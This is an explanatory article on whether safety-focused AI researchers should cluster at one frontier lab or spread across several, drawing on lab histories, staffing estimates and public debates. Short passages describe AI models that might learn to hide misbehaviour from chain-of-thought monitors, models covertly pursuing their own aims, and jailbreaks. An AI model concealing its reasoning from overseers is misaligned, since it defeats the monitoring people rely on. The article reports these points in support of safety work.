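# Should safety-minded AI researchers concentrate at one frontier lab or spread across several?

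## What is the choice between one lab and several?

Many people who work on AI believe that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Some of them want to make the most capable systems safer by working at the companies that build them, and they have to choose which company to join. One view is that they should gather at a single company, usually Anthropic, where enough of them working together could do better research and steer the company. Others think every company needs a competent safety team, so the next good researcher should go where such people are scarce.

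Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety-minded researchers choose their work largely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and may hold any job title. Safety staff are people employed to do safety work, whether or not they share that motivation.

A researcher who tests whether language models deceive the people overseeing them has two job offers. At the larger lab, she would join 120 safety staff, several of whom work on her exact problem and have already written the software she needs. At the smaller lab, she would join a team of three, build her own tools, and spend much of her week on urgent checks before product releases, but nobody else there does her kind of work. Both jobs offer the same pay and computing power. To judge which would reduce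 risk more, she needs to consider team size along with what she would add at each lab, who would get the job if she refused it, and whether the leaders of either company would listen to her.

A safety researcher's choice of lab is separate from the disputed question of whether someone worried about catastrophe should work at any frontier lab. It is also separate from how many labs there should be. On that question, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do net harm by concentrating power.

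### How a lab employee can reduce risk

Two people with "safety" in their titles may do very different work. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to describe their safety teams. OpenAI listed groups that test models for dangerous capabilities, groups that study the computations inside a model (interpretability), and groups that work on oversight and "anti-scheming" (stopping models from covertly pursuing their own aims). Anthropic named interpretability, alignment science (research on making models do what their developers intend), safeguards, and a "frontier red team", which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. The Chinese developer Z.ai described a more modest effort, a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, including defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore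 its restrictions).

Much of this work is research on how to train, test and monitor models so that they behave as intended. A published result can help every other lab, and when it does, the researcher's employer matters mainly for the colleagues, models and computing power it provides.

Getting safeguards built into products is another way to reduce risk, and it depends far more on where a person works. OpenAI described an example to the Future of Life Institute. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and its staff monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards reasoning that merely looks good, a model may learn to keep misbehaviour out of the text, so OpenAI tries not to grade it. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of this reasoning while training several released models. It fixed the faulty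 reward pathways and reported no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. An outsider who couldn't see the training process could hardly have caught the mistake. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career guide on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation), argues more generally that insiders who design safety processes have better access to the people and systems those processes are for.

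The remaining route is to influence executives, who have the formal power to decide whether to release or delay a model and how much to spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' consent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if danger approached. Employees who want a different decision must therefore persuade or pressure the executives.

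Safety-minded researchers may also influence their colleagues. In a forum discussion, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, one commenter bets that researchers who make models more capable would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. This is a guess about human nature with no data behind it, but much of the case for spreading out rests on similar guesses.

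The best lab for a researcher can depend on which of these routes she takes. A safeguard protects the products of the company that installs it, and an employee can get a hearing only from her own executives. Someone who is good at getting releases delayed therefore has more reason to join a lab with few safety staff than someone who is good at research that others can reuse.

### What one more person adds

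Marginal value is what one more person adds, given those already there. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. The two differ whenever the employer would have filled the post anyway.

In a made-up example, a year of the researcher's work would reduce risk by 10 units at the larger lab, where she would have good tools and good colleagues, but by only 6 at the smaller lab, where she would have neither. The larger lab's offer is better by marginal value. But that lab has many strong applicants, and the one it would hire in her place would achieve 9, so her counterfactual impact there is only 1. The smaller lab has few applicants, and its next choice would achieve 2, so her counterfactual impact there is 4. By this measure, the smaller lab's offer is better.

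| | Her work | The runner-up's work | Her counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger lab | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Smaller lab | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The result depends on two assumptions that often fail. One is that each lab has a fixed number of posts. If the larger lab hires everyone who meets its standard, the researcher displaces no one and her counterfactual impact there is the full 10. The other is that the runner-up does nothing useful after a rejection. Suppose the larger lab's runner-up would instead take a safety job elsewhere, worth 7 units, that would otherwise stay empty. If the researcher joins the larger lab, that job gets filled and her total rises to 8. If the smaller lab's runner-up would leave the field after a rejection, the larger lab is ahead again, by 8 to 4.

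People outside a hiring committee can't easily see how close the runners-up come. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* describes some of these roles as very hard to fill because they require a lot of skill, sometimes many years of experience, and a thorough understanding of both the risks and the technology. If so, the gap between the best candidate and the next is often wide, and 9 is too high for the runner-up. But the guide discusses the roles as a group, and her choice depends on how the gap differs between labs.

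### How many safety staff each lab has

The figures people usually cite come from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Olson argued that the labs' staffing shows a "disturbing imbalance" between safety and the race for more powerful systems. The labs had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent, worked full time on safety.

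Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for signs of safety-related work. Its count included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It treated security and protecting users from psychosis as safety work, along with aligning AI with human values. The total therefore includes people who have little to do with catastrophic risk and omits anyone whose public profile shows no sign of safety work, and nobody outside the companies knows which error is larger.

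OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low, but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai found 119 people, replied that this "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that it embeds safety across its key teams. The companies have an interest in higher figures, but they also know the true ones and could settle the dispute by publishing them.

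The figures for the other labs are less reliable. A figure of about 200 for OpenAI circulates, for instance in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous digest of the column, but the column doesn't contain it and the digest cites no other source. If it were right, only about 50 of the 373 would be left for Google DeepMind, which told the columnist that it had "an extensive team" on safety.

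The claim that xAI had two or three safety staff has a firmer basis. It appears in a Washington Post investigation, as retold in *Grok* on the Greek news site enikos.gr. Two people familiar with the company said that for most of 2025 it had two or three employees on the team for preventing serious harms, such as users building cyberweapons with xAI's chatbot. Comparable teams at OpenAI and other rivals numbered in the dozens, according to the same passage. Comparing xAI's two or three with 200 at OpenAI therefore exaggerates the gap, which is large anyway, because the OpenAI figure covers a broader category of staff. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, from February 2026, a former employee alleges that there is "zero safety whatsoever" at the company. The former employee is anonymous and disgruntled, but the Future of Life Institute, using evidence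 up to June 2026, also found no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

The institute's survey is the closest thing to a later count, but it produced almost no numbers. The institute asked each company how many technical staff worked on each safety team, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no sizes, Z.ai answered "10+", and xAI did not return the survey. The public evidence is enough to say that xAI's team has been far smaller than those of its main American rivals, but not to rank those rivals.

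Any such figure also goes out of date quickly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work) had left by August 2024. Glass.ai looked for a broader group, so the two figures do not form a trend. The percentage of staff working on safety also falls when a company hires salespeople. The research organisation Epoch AI found that over a year sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. If a lab keeps 100 safety staff while growing from 1,000 employees to 1,500, the safety share drops from 10 per cent to under 7.

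Headcount also doesn't measure output. According to the column in Mint, one person was the primary author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, and a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of each company's research instead, but warns at the start that the link between this measure and the thing of interest is dubious.

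### Why job titles and convictions give different pictures

A lab can have the most safety staff without having the most safety-minded employees. Imagine two labs with 1,000 employees each. Lab A has 150 safety staff, but only 60 of them took the job mainly because they fear a catastrophe; the rest wanted interesting, well-paid work. Another 40 safety-minded people work in other departments. Lab B has 80 safety staff, 75 of them safety-minded, and 300 more safety-minded people who train models, run computing clusters or write policy. Lab B therefore has 375 safety-minded employees to Lab A's 100, despite having a smaller safety staff.

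Anthropic, which has drawn safety-minded people since its founding, in effect claims to resemble Lab B when it says that safety is "not siloed into one function". The claim can't be checked without figures, but there is evidence that concern about AI extends well beyond safety departments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed a call for the US government to help them pace AI progress. That is more than three times the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found, though at a different set of companies, so the signatories can hardly all be safety staff. But a signature is weak evidence of why someone chose a job, and people may sign for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) describes elite researchers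 as leading a revolt inside their companies.

If the researcher with two offers plans to do research or build safeguards, she should look at the number of safety staff at each lab, since they would be her collaborators and she could see from them which work still needs doing. If she hopes to change the leaders' decisions, she needs to know how many people across the whole company would back her, which she can't work out from the safety headcount.

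## How did safety-minded researchers come to gather at Anthropic?

Safety-minded researchers had been joining AI companies for about ten years before Anthropic existed. Some of the first joined DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in London in 2010. Its investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded research on catastrophic risk. Google bought the company in 2014. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, built early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's comparisons of a model's outputs to train it towards the ones they prefer.

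Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 because they did not want Google alone to control a technology as powerful as AI. Their nonprofit lab, a rival to Google's DeepMind, gave safety-minded researchers a second place to work. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's earlier employees as people from AI research or safety communities, unlike the product, sales and marketing staff who came later.

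These researchers worked together despite having different employers. In 2017 Leike, at DeepMind, published a paper on learning from human preferences with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were at OpenAI. Some also changed labs. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety group for DeepMind in 2019, and Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021. According to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Irving brought with him a memo urging DeepMind to build larger language models. Safety researchers who change employers can bring ideas for making models more capable as well as safer.

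### The group that left OpenAI

Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, as Fortune (2023) recounts. The Decoder describes him as a former head of safety at OpenAI, and Daniela led safety and policy there for part of 2020. With their departure, OpenAI lost some of its best model builders as well as people who worked on safety. Amodei had co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and three other future Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, had also helped write a January 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

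Accounts differ on why they left. The Decoder says that the group objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft got involved in 2019. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Amodei said it was false that they left because of the Microsoft deal or a dislike of commercial work, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI cautiously, honestly and in a way that could earn trust. By June 2026 he was emphasising his differences with OpenAI's leaders more. Business Today (2026) quotes him asking why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". In the same interview, he said that disagreements over safety alone would not have made him leave.

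Hao adds that the group wanted more control over how AI developed. She also writes that the founders expected the cost of training a competitive model to keep rising, so they thought anyone who wanted to start a rival had to do it soon. Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor and gave his accounts years after the event, so they are better evidence of how he justifies the move now than of what he thought in 2020.

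He has since turned his justification into general advice on how to change an AI company. "It is incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision," he told Fridman, and NDTV reported that he gave similar advice in 2026. He thinks people who disagree with their leaders should leave with colleagues they trust and run what he calls a "clean experiment". He believes that if the new company's practices appeal to customers, the public and potential recruits, competitors will copy them more readily than they would have listened to a dissenting employee. He calls this a "race to the top", and says it doesn't matter which company wins as long as the good practices spread.

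The argument is easier for a founder to use than for a new recruit. Someone who joins Anthropic today joins Amodei's vision, and if she comes to disagree with it, she will be arguing with someone else's vision. The argument also doesn't clearly favour gathering everyone at one lab. Amodei credited individuals at other companies with pushing for something similar when Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. By his own account, Anthropic's example spreads partly because people at rival labs take it up. If they all moved to Anthropic, fewer people would be left at those labs to do that.

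Amodei also tried to keep the company like-minded as it grew. He told Fridman that he would rather have 100 talented people who shared the company's mission than 1,000 of whom only 200 did, and that Anthropic had slowed its hiring as it approached 1,000 employees. A company that hires people for their commitment to its mission will end up with people who are worried about AI, even if it never tries to draw them away from other labs.

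### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI still had safety researchers after Anthropic's founders left, and in July 2023 it gave them a much larger public role. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike would lead it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and said helping to make other companies' models safe was an important part of the work.

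The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of computing power, or "compute", to multiply its work. They first hoped to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge by having AI systems help with the judging. They would then search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. As a final test, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. All of this takes a lot of compute, so the amount the team received would largely determine how much of the plan it could try.

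OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years. This pledge was ambiguous. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it might have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, which is 5 a year. If its supply then grew to 500 units a year, 5 units would be only 1 per cent of it. The announcement also said many teams would contribute to solving the problem, so OpenAI could have counted other groups' compute toward the pledge.

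The team never got close to 20 per cent by any calculation, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on interviews with about six people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets and routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. One said nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent. The promise might even have allowed OpenAI to provide 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the promised amount in the fourth.

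Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so there is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was so vague.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments over resources. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If so, even Sutskever, a co-founder, had been unable to get the team what OpenAI had promised, and his absence can't fully explain the shortage.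 The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that it had lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and Leike resigned early the next day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI former safety leader Jan Leike joins rival AI startup Anthropic* (2024). On 17 May Leike published his reasons, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team, which was less than a year old, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

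OpenAI presented this as a reorganisation. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted safety work to rely more on testing models under development. This has some merit because a researcher who works beside the people training a model can find its faults sooner. But a researcher on a general team has no leader whose main job is to demand computing power for alignment. Despite his headline, Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

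### Where the team's members went

On 28 May, less than two weeks after resigning, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on using AI to help people supervise AI, on training strong models under weaker supervision, and on automating alignment research. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) called the job almost identical to his old one.

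OpenAI can still use whatever Leike's new team publishes, but it can't easily replace his knowledge of its models or his willingness to press its executives.

The rest of the team did not follow him as a group. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI reassigned the members who remained. More safety researchers left over the summer. Goldman reported that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had gone by August, based on an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who had quit in April. He counted about 16 remaining of some 30. Goldman named Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among those who left. Kokotajlo's count included people outside the Superalignment team, and it does not show how many of those who left went to Anthropic.

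Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and unready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks. But he said that he couldn't speak for everyone, and Schulman gave a different reason. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Schulman said he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", praised its leaders for investing in the subject, and called the decision a personal one about how to focus his efforts. Politeness may explain some of this, since people who leave a company often speak well of it, but Schulman may also have meant what he said. Fear of losing his shares is a less likely explanation. OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened to take departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, but Kahn reported that in May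 2024, before Schulman left, Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

### Moves since 2025

Schulman left Anthropic after about six months to join the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. At about the same time, Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, to work on safety. Karnofsky had previously run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Joe Carlsmith later left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic as well. Fortune (2025) reported Karnofsky's appointment alongside that of Niki Parmar, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Anthropic also competes for people like Parmar who make models more capable, so a count of everyone who moves there would not cover only safety researchers.

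Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic's pre-training team to use Claude to speed up the team's research. Pre-training is the stage at which a model acquires its basic knowledge and abilities. The announcement of his move mentions an exciting period at the frontier and a wish to return to research, but not safety. *Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, an unsigned 2026 web article from Intelligibberish, quotes that announcement, yet treats his arrival as confirmation that researchers who care about safety gravitate to Anthropic. Other people on the article's list of those who left OpenAI went to Meta, Google DeepMind and several startups.

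Lazzaro claimed more carefully in 2024 that Anthropic had benefited most from departures over safety. Her examples were Leike and Anthropic's own founders. They were senior, and their moves may influence others, but they are too few to show where most safety-minded researchers went.

At least one researcher moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then decided that neither company was acceptable. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at the two companies (Huamani, 2026). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automatically increase their own capabilities. He also called on other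 employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Coxon worked on pre-training, so a tally of safety staff would not have included him. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). People rarely give up that much money for a belief they don't hold, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. That doesn't make him right about the companies, and one resignation can't show how many of his former colleagues agree with him.

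### Does splitting a lab speed up the race?

OpenAI's founders created a competitor to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders created a competitor to OpenAI. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where many people worried about AI write), explains why this might be dangerous. After a lab splits, people who used to cooperate start to compete, so both groups hurry towards transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly), while safety researchers outside the two companies work no faster than before. The companies are also likely to neglect their own safety work more than their capabilities work, because capabilities keep them in the race.

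The post also lists several considerations on the other side. One is that the new company may compete on safety too, to prepare for regulation or to attract talented staff. Leike's move is some evidence that a reputation for safety helps with recruitment. Responsible scaling policies are a better test of whether companies compete on safety, because Amodei says Anthropic's policy prompted people at other companies to push for similar ones. Such pledges did spread, but the companies later weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Competition on safety therefore seems to have raised standards only temporarily.

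A split might also make people less productive, since each company has to rebuild what they used to share, and rivalry might encourage secrecy that slows everyone else down. The post suggests that competition speeds up straightforward engineering, such as building larger models, more than it speeds up new discoveries. So a split would do more harm if powerful AI needs only larger models than if it still needs a breakthrough. Anthropic's founders had helped show how far larger models could go, which makes the danger greater in their case.

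Another reply is that a competing lab was bound to appear, so it was better to have one that cared about safety. This was less obvious in 2021 than it looks now. Hao reports that Google and other companies did not put very large sums into language models until November 2022, when OpenAI, the lab Anthropic's founders had left, released ChatGPT. Anthropic had already trained its first version of Claude that spring but, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

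The group probably would not have slowed OpenAI down by staying, either. Hao reports that Amodei had argued at OpenAI for training GPT-3 as large as possible, to extend the company's lead and give it time to make the model safe before release. OpenAI might have moved faster with his group than without it. Whether the split sped up the race overall depends on how much work OpenAI lost and how much pressure Anthropic later put on it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the split, but records showing that OpenAI brought releases forward because of Anthropic would count heavily against it.

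None of this applies directly to someone choosing between two existing labs. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't create a new competitor, though she may still help one company catch up with the other.

### Many decisions and no plan

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic planned their companies, but there is no sign that anyone worked out how many safety-minded researchers each lab needed. Kokotajlo said the 2024 departures from OpenAI had "not been like a coordinated thing", and that he thought people were "individually giving up".

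Researchers can end up at the same lab by deciding separately. Once Leike was at Anthropic, it became a better place for anyone who wanted to work on the problems he studied, and each person who joined for that reason made it more attractive to the next. Disappointment with OpenAI also led people to Anthropic. Each of them could have chosen sensibly without considering what OpenAI lost, or whether Google DeepMind or Meta needed them more. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about whether gathering at Anthropic reduces risk most, since an arrangement nobody planned may turn out well or badly.

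Leike wanted OpenAI to keep people who would push for safety. Goldman (2024) reported that when he explained his resignation, he told OpenAI's employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them. Eleven days later he announced that he was working for Anthropic.

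## What have researchers and career advisers argued in public?

In late 2024, a few months after Leike moved to Anthropic, Mark Xu published a short post, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, that made the case for Google DeepMind. Xu studied alignment at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked at neither lab. Two DeepMind employees replied, along with several people who disagreed with him. Few other public discussions deal so directly with how researchers should divide themselves between labs.

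### Xu's case for Google DeepMind

Xu thought Google DeepMind could plausibly build "the smartest" models because it had many talented people and a lot of computing capacity, and he linked to Epoch AI's data on that capacity. If the most dangerous system may well come from DeepMind, people worried about catastrophe should want a strong safety department there before that system is built.

Xu also thought Anthropic was vulnerable because it rented its computing power. Amazon, for instance, might build its own competing models and stop renting out most of its machines, though Xu gave no evidence that it intended to. If that happened, Anthropic's researchers could change jobs, and other labs could still use their published work. But they would lose any standing they had earned with Anthropic's executives, so the risk matters more to researchers who hope to influence a company than to those who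 mainly write papers.

Xu's most general argument was that people who choose the more pleasant job will keep choosing Anthropic even after the next researcher would do more good at DeepMind. He believed that Anthropic had a stronger safety culture, which made it more pleasant for the average safety researcher. This is a reason to expect too many people at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that there are too many, because a good culture may also help people do better work. A commenter called kave replied that the answer depends on whether safety at a lab is an "O-ring process", which one weak part can ruin, or a "Swiss-cheese process", in which several imperfect layers back each other up.

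Location had been another reason to prefer Anthropic, which is in San Francisco. Xu pointed out that DeepMind had recently started a safety team in the Bay Area, so people who lived there could now join it without moving. He had also heard that many safety researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind at all. He called this an error but admitted that he had no first-hand evidence of it. He thanked Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at DeepMind, for inspiring the post. Nanda was well placed to know what DeepMind needed, but he also had an interest in recruiting for it.

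Xu gave more weight to a safety researcher's choice between a frontier lab and an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, than to the choice of which lab to join.

### The replies to Xu

One commenter replied with three reasons to prefer Anthropic. Strong researchers may become more productive when they work together, by learning from one another and getting better feedback. Anthropic probably gives each safety researcher more computing power. DeepMind is much larger and more bureaucratic, so Anthropic may be easier to influence. The commenter called the claim about computing power a guess and gave no figures for the other two.

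Xu and this commenter disagreed most about how a safety researcher does good. Xu accepted that office politics might make people less productive at DeepMind, but he thought this mattered most if a researcher's impact came mainly from her research, which he considered "possible but not that plausible". The commenter thought research productivity probably mattered more than anything else. Neither tried to show that their view was right. The question would be easier to settle for one researcher than for the whole field, because a researcher usually knows whether her work has changed what other people do and whether executives have ever taken her advice.

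Another commenter defended alignment research "conducted wherever" and argued that if a lab publishes a result, people shouldn't object too much to where it came from. On this view, a few more researchers at DeepMind would neither stop the companies racing each other nor make the race worse.

The most pessimistic reply about DeepMind came from someone who called himself Ray and had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of DeepMind and Anthropic. He said his view depended on whether outsiders or staff could still change how DeepMind makes decisions, and on how close Anthropic was to a good enough safety culture. His best guess was that Anthropic still fell short and that DeepMind was "just too intractably far gone". He hoped people could make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab" (another term for a frontier lab). He thought having at least one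 seemed good for the world, though he found it hard to explain why.

Ray worried that a company's official procedures can be "fake", existing on paper while the company follows its incentives. He thought DeepMind was too large, and had too few people who understood this, for anyone to fix it. He thought Anthropic had enough people with roughly the right aims, including among its leaders, for change to be possible. If he is right, a researcher could do more for a lab's culture at Anthropic, even though DeepMind has a greater shortage of people like her. One more such person achieves little unless a company already has nearly enough of them to change it, in which case she could be decisive.

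Ray's contact with both companies makes his view more than a guess, but he was judging them from outside. He also cited OpenAI, where he said pessimistic predictions about the company's culture had come true. That is a good reason to distrust official promises, but it doesn't show that DeepMind is harder to change than Anthropic. He said he would change his mind if someone at DeepMind who really understood how decisions can be fake could explain why the company could still be fixed. He assumed that confidentiality and internal politics would keep Nanda and Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, from saying anything convincing in public, which, if true, leaves readers no way to find out whether he is wrong.

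Ray set a demanding test for Anthropic too. He wanted its leaders to use some of their public standing to explain why the risk is so hard to deal with, and to plan for circumstances in which they would campaign for governments to shut down AI development worldwide for 20 years or more. A brief pause by one company would not satisfy him. Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause on its own, so on that point it is now further from what he asked for.

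A different commenter thought people overestimated Anthropic's lead over DeepMind on safety. DeepMind seemed to have thought harder about international coordination. Hassabis had supported a "CERN for AI", modelled on the jointly funded European physics laboratory, and a team under Allan Dafoe had written about other international proposals, while Anthropic had said very little on the subject. But the commenter noted that Google has the final say over DeepMind, so it is unclear how much Hassabis's opinions or Dafoe's papers will matter. The commenter also had the impression that Google had been neutral or hostile towards SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, while Anthropic eventually said that the bill's benefits outweighed its costs. Hassabis's support for the idea and Anthropic's position on the bill are on the public record, but the commenter was guessing about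 how enthusiastic each company's policy staff were in private.

### What the DeepMind employees said

Both DeepMind employees in the discussion liked Xu's post. One agreed with its main claim, called DeepMind's alignment team a great place to work, and said it was important for all labs building AGI to have good safety teams. The other worked on the new Bay Area team and invited readers to apply. They knew the team's working conditions first-hand, but they were also recruiting for it. Neither said how much computing power a researcher there gets or whether Google's executives listen to the team, which is harder for applicants to learn from other sources.

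The Bay Area employee did dispute one of Xu's warnings, that people who join a frontier lab might later seem "corrupted" to the wider world. Xu had compared them to someone who joins an oil company to reduce its emissions and loses the trust of climate campaigners. The employee cited three people who had done well after leaving frontier labs. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center and then led AI safety at a US government institute. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

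Xu replied that he did not think people on safety teams had a bad reputation yet, but worried that they would in the future, for instance after an AI disaster that killed many people but not everyone. The employee's examples don't answer this worry, because all three careers came before any such disaster. The risk Xu described would also exist at either company, and gathering researchers at one lab would increase it only if the public blamed that lab in particular.

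### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good through their work, avoided choosing between the labs in a review first published in June 2023. *Should you work at a leading AI company?* preserves the text. The organisation had surveyed experts on the subject twice, but under "Recommended organisations" it wrote, "We're really not sure." It said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) more seriously than other companies. Some of the people it consulted had strong opinions about which of the three was best, but they disagreed with each other substantially.

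In the 2023 review, 80,000 Hours gave an argument for spreading out but did not press it. It thought Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were worth considering because they needed more people who cared about AI safety. But it guessed that they were worse choices for most of its readers because they had no teams working on existential safety.

When 80,000 Hours posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested that the choice of lab was an important part of a career plan and encouraged the organisation to be more opinionated. 80,000 Hours repeated that it was unsure, but agreed that a confident answer, or even a confident list of considerations, would be useful.

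In August 2024, 80,000 Hours substantially revised the review, by then drawing on three surveys. In the revised text, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, it gave three reasons for concern about OpenAI:

- During the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, he had seemed willing to take OpenAI's staff to Microsoft, where its nonprofit mission would not bind them.
- Senior members of the Superalignment team had resigned, citing a lack of support.
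- From 2024 into 2025, OpenAI was trying to end its nonprofit's direct control of the company (80,000 Hours must have added part of this after the main revision).

It concluded that the first of these cast doubt on whether OpenAI's leaders or structure would reliably put safety first.

80,000 Hours also changed its advice about influence. In 2023, it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages of working there. Its revised review drops this from the list and says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though it can be a bonus for someone who also plans to do good in other ways. This advice challenges both sides of the debate about where to work, since those who want to build a critical mass at Anthropic hope to steer it, and many of those who want to spread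 out hope that a few people can steer every lab.

The nonprofit also broadened its warnings about jobs outside safety. In 2023, it advised readers to avoid certain positions, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt very good about the company. By the time of the revision, it thought the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including operations and human resources, served mainly to help the company succeed and to speed up AI. It recommended avoiding them unless the reader trusted the company's leaders and structures.

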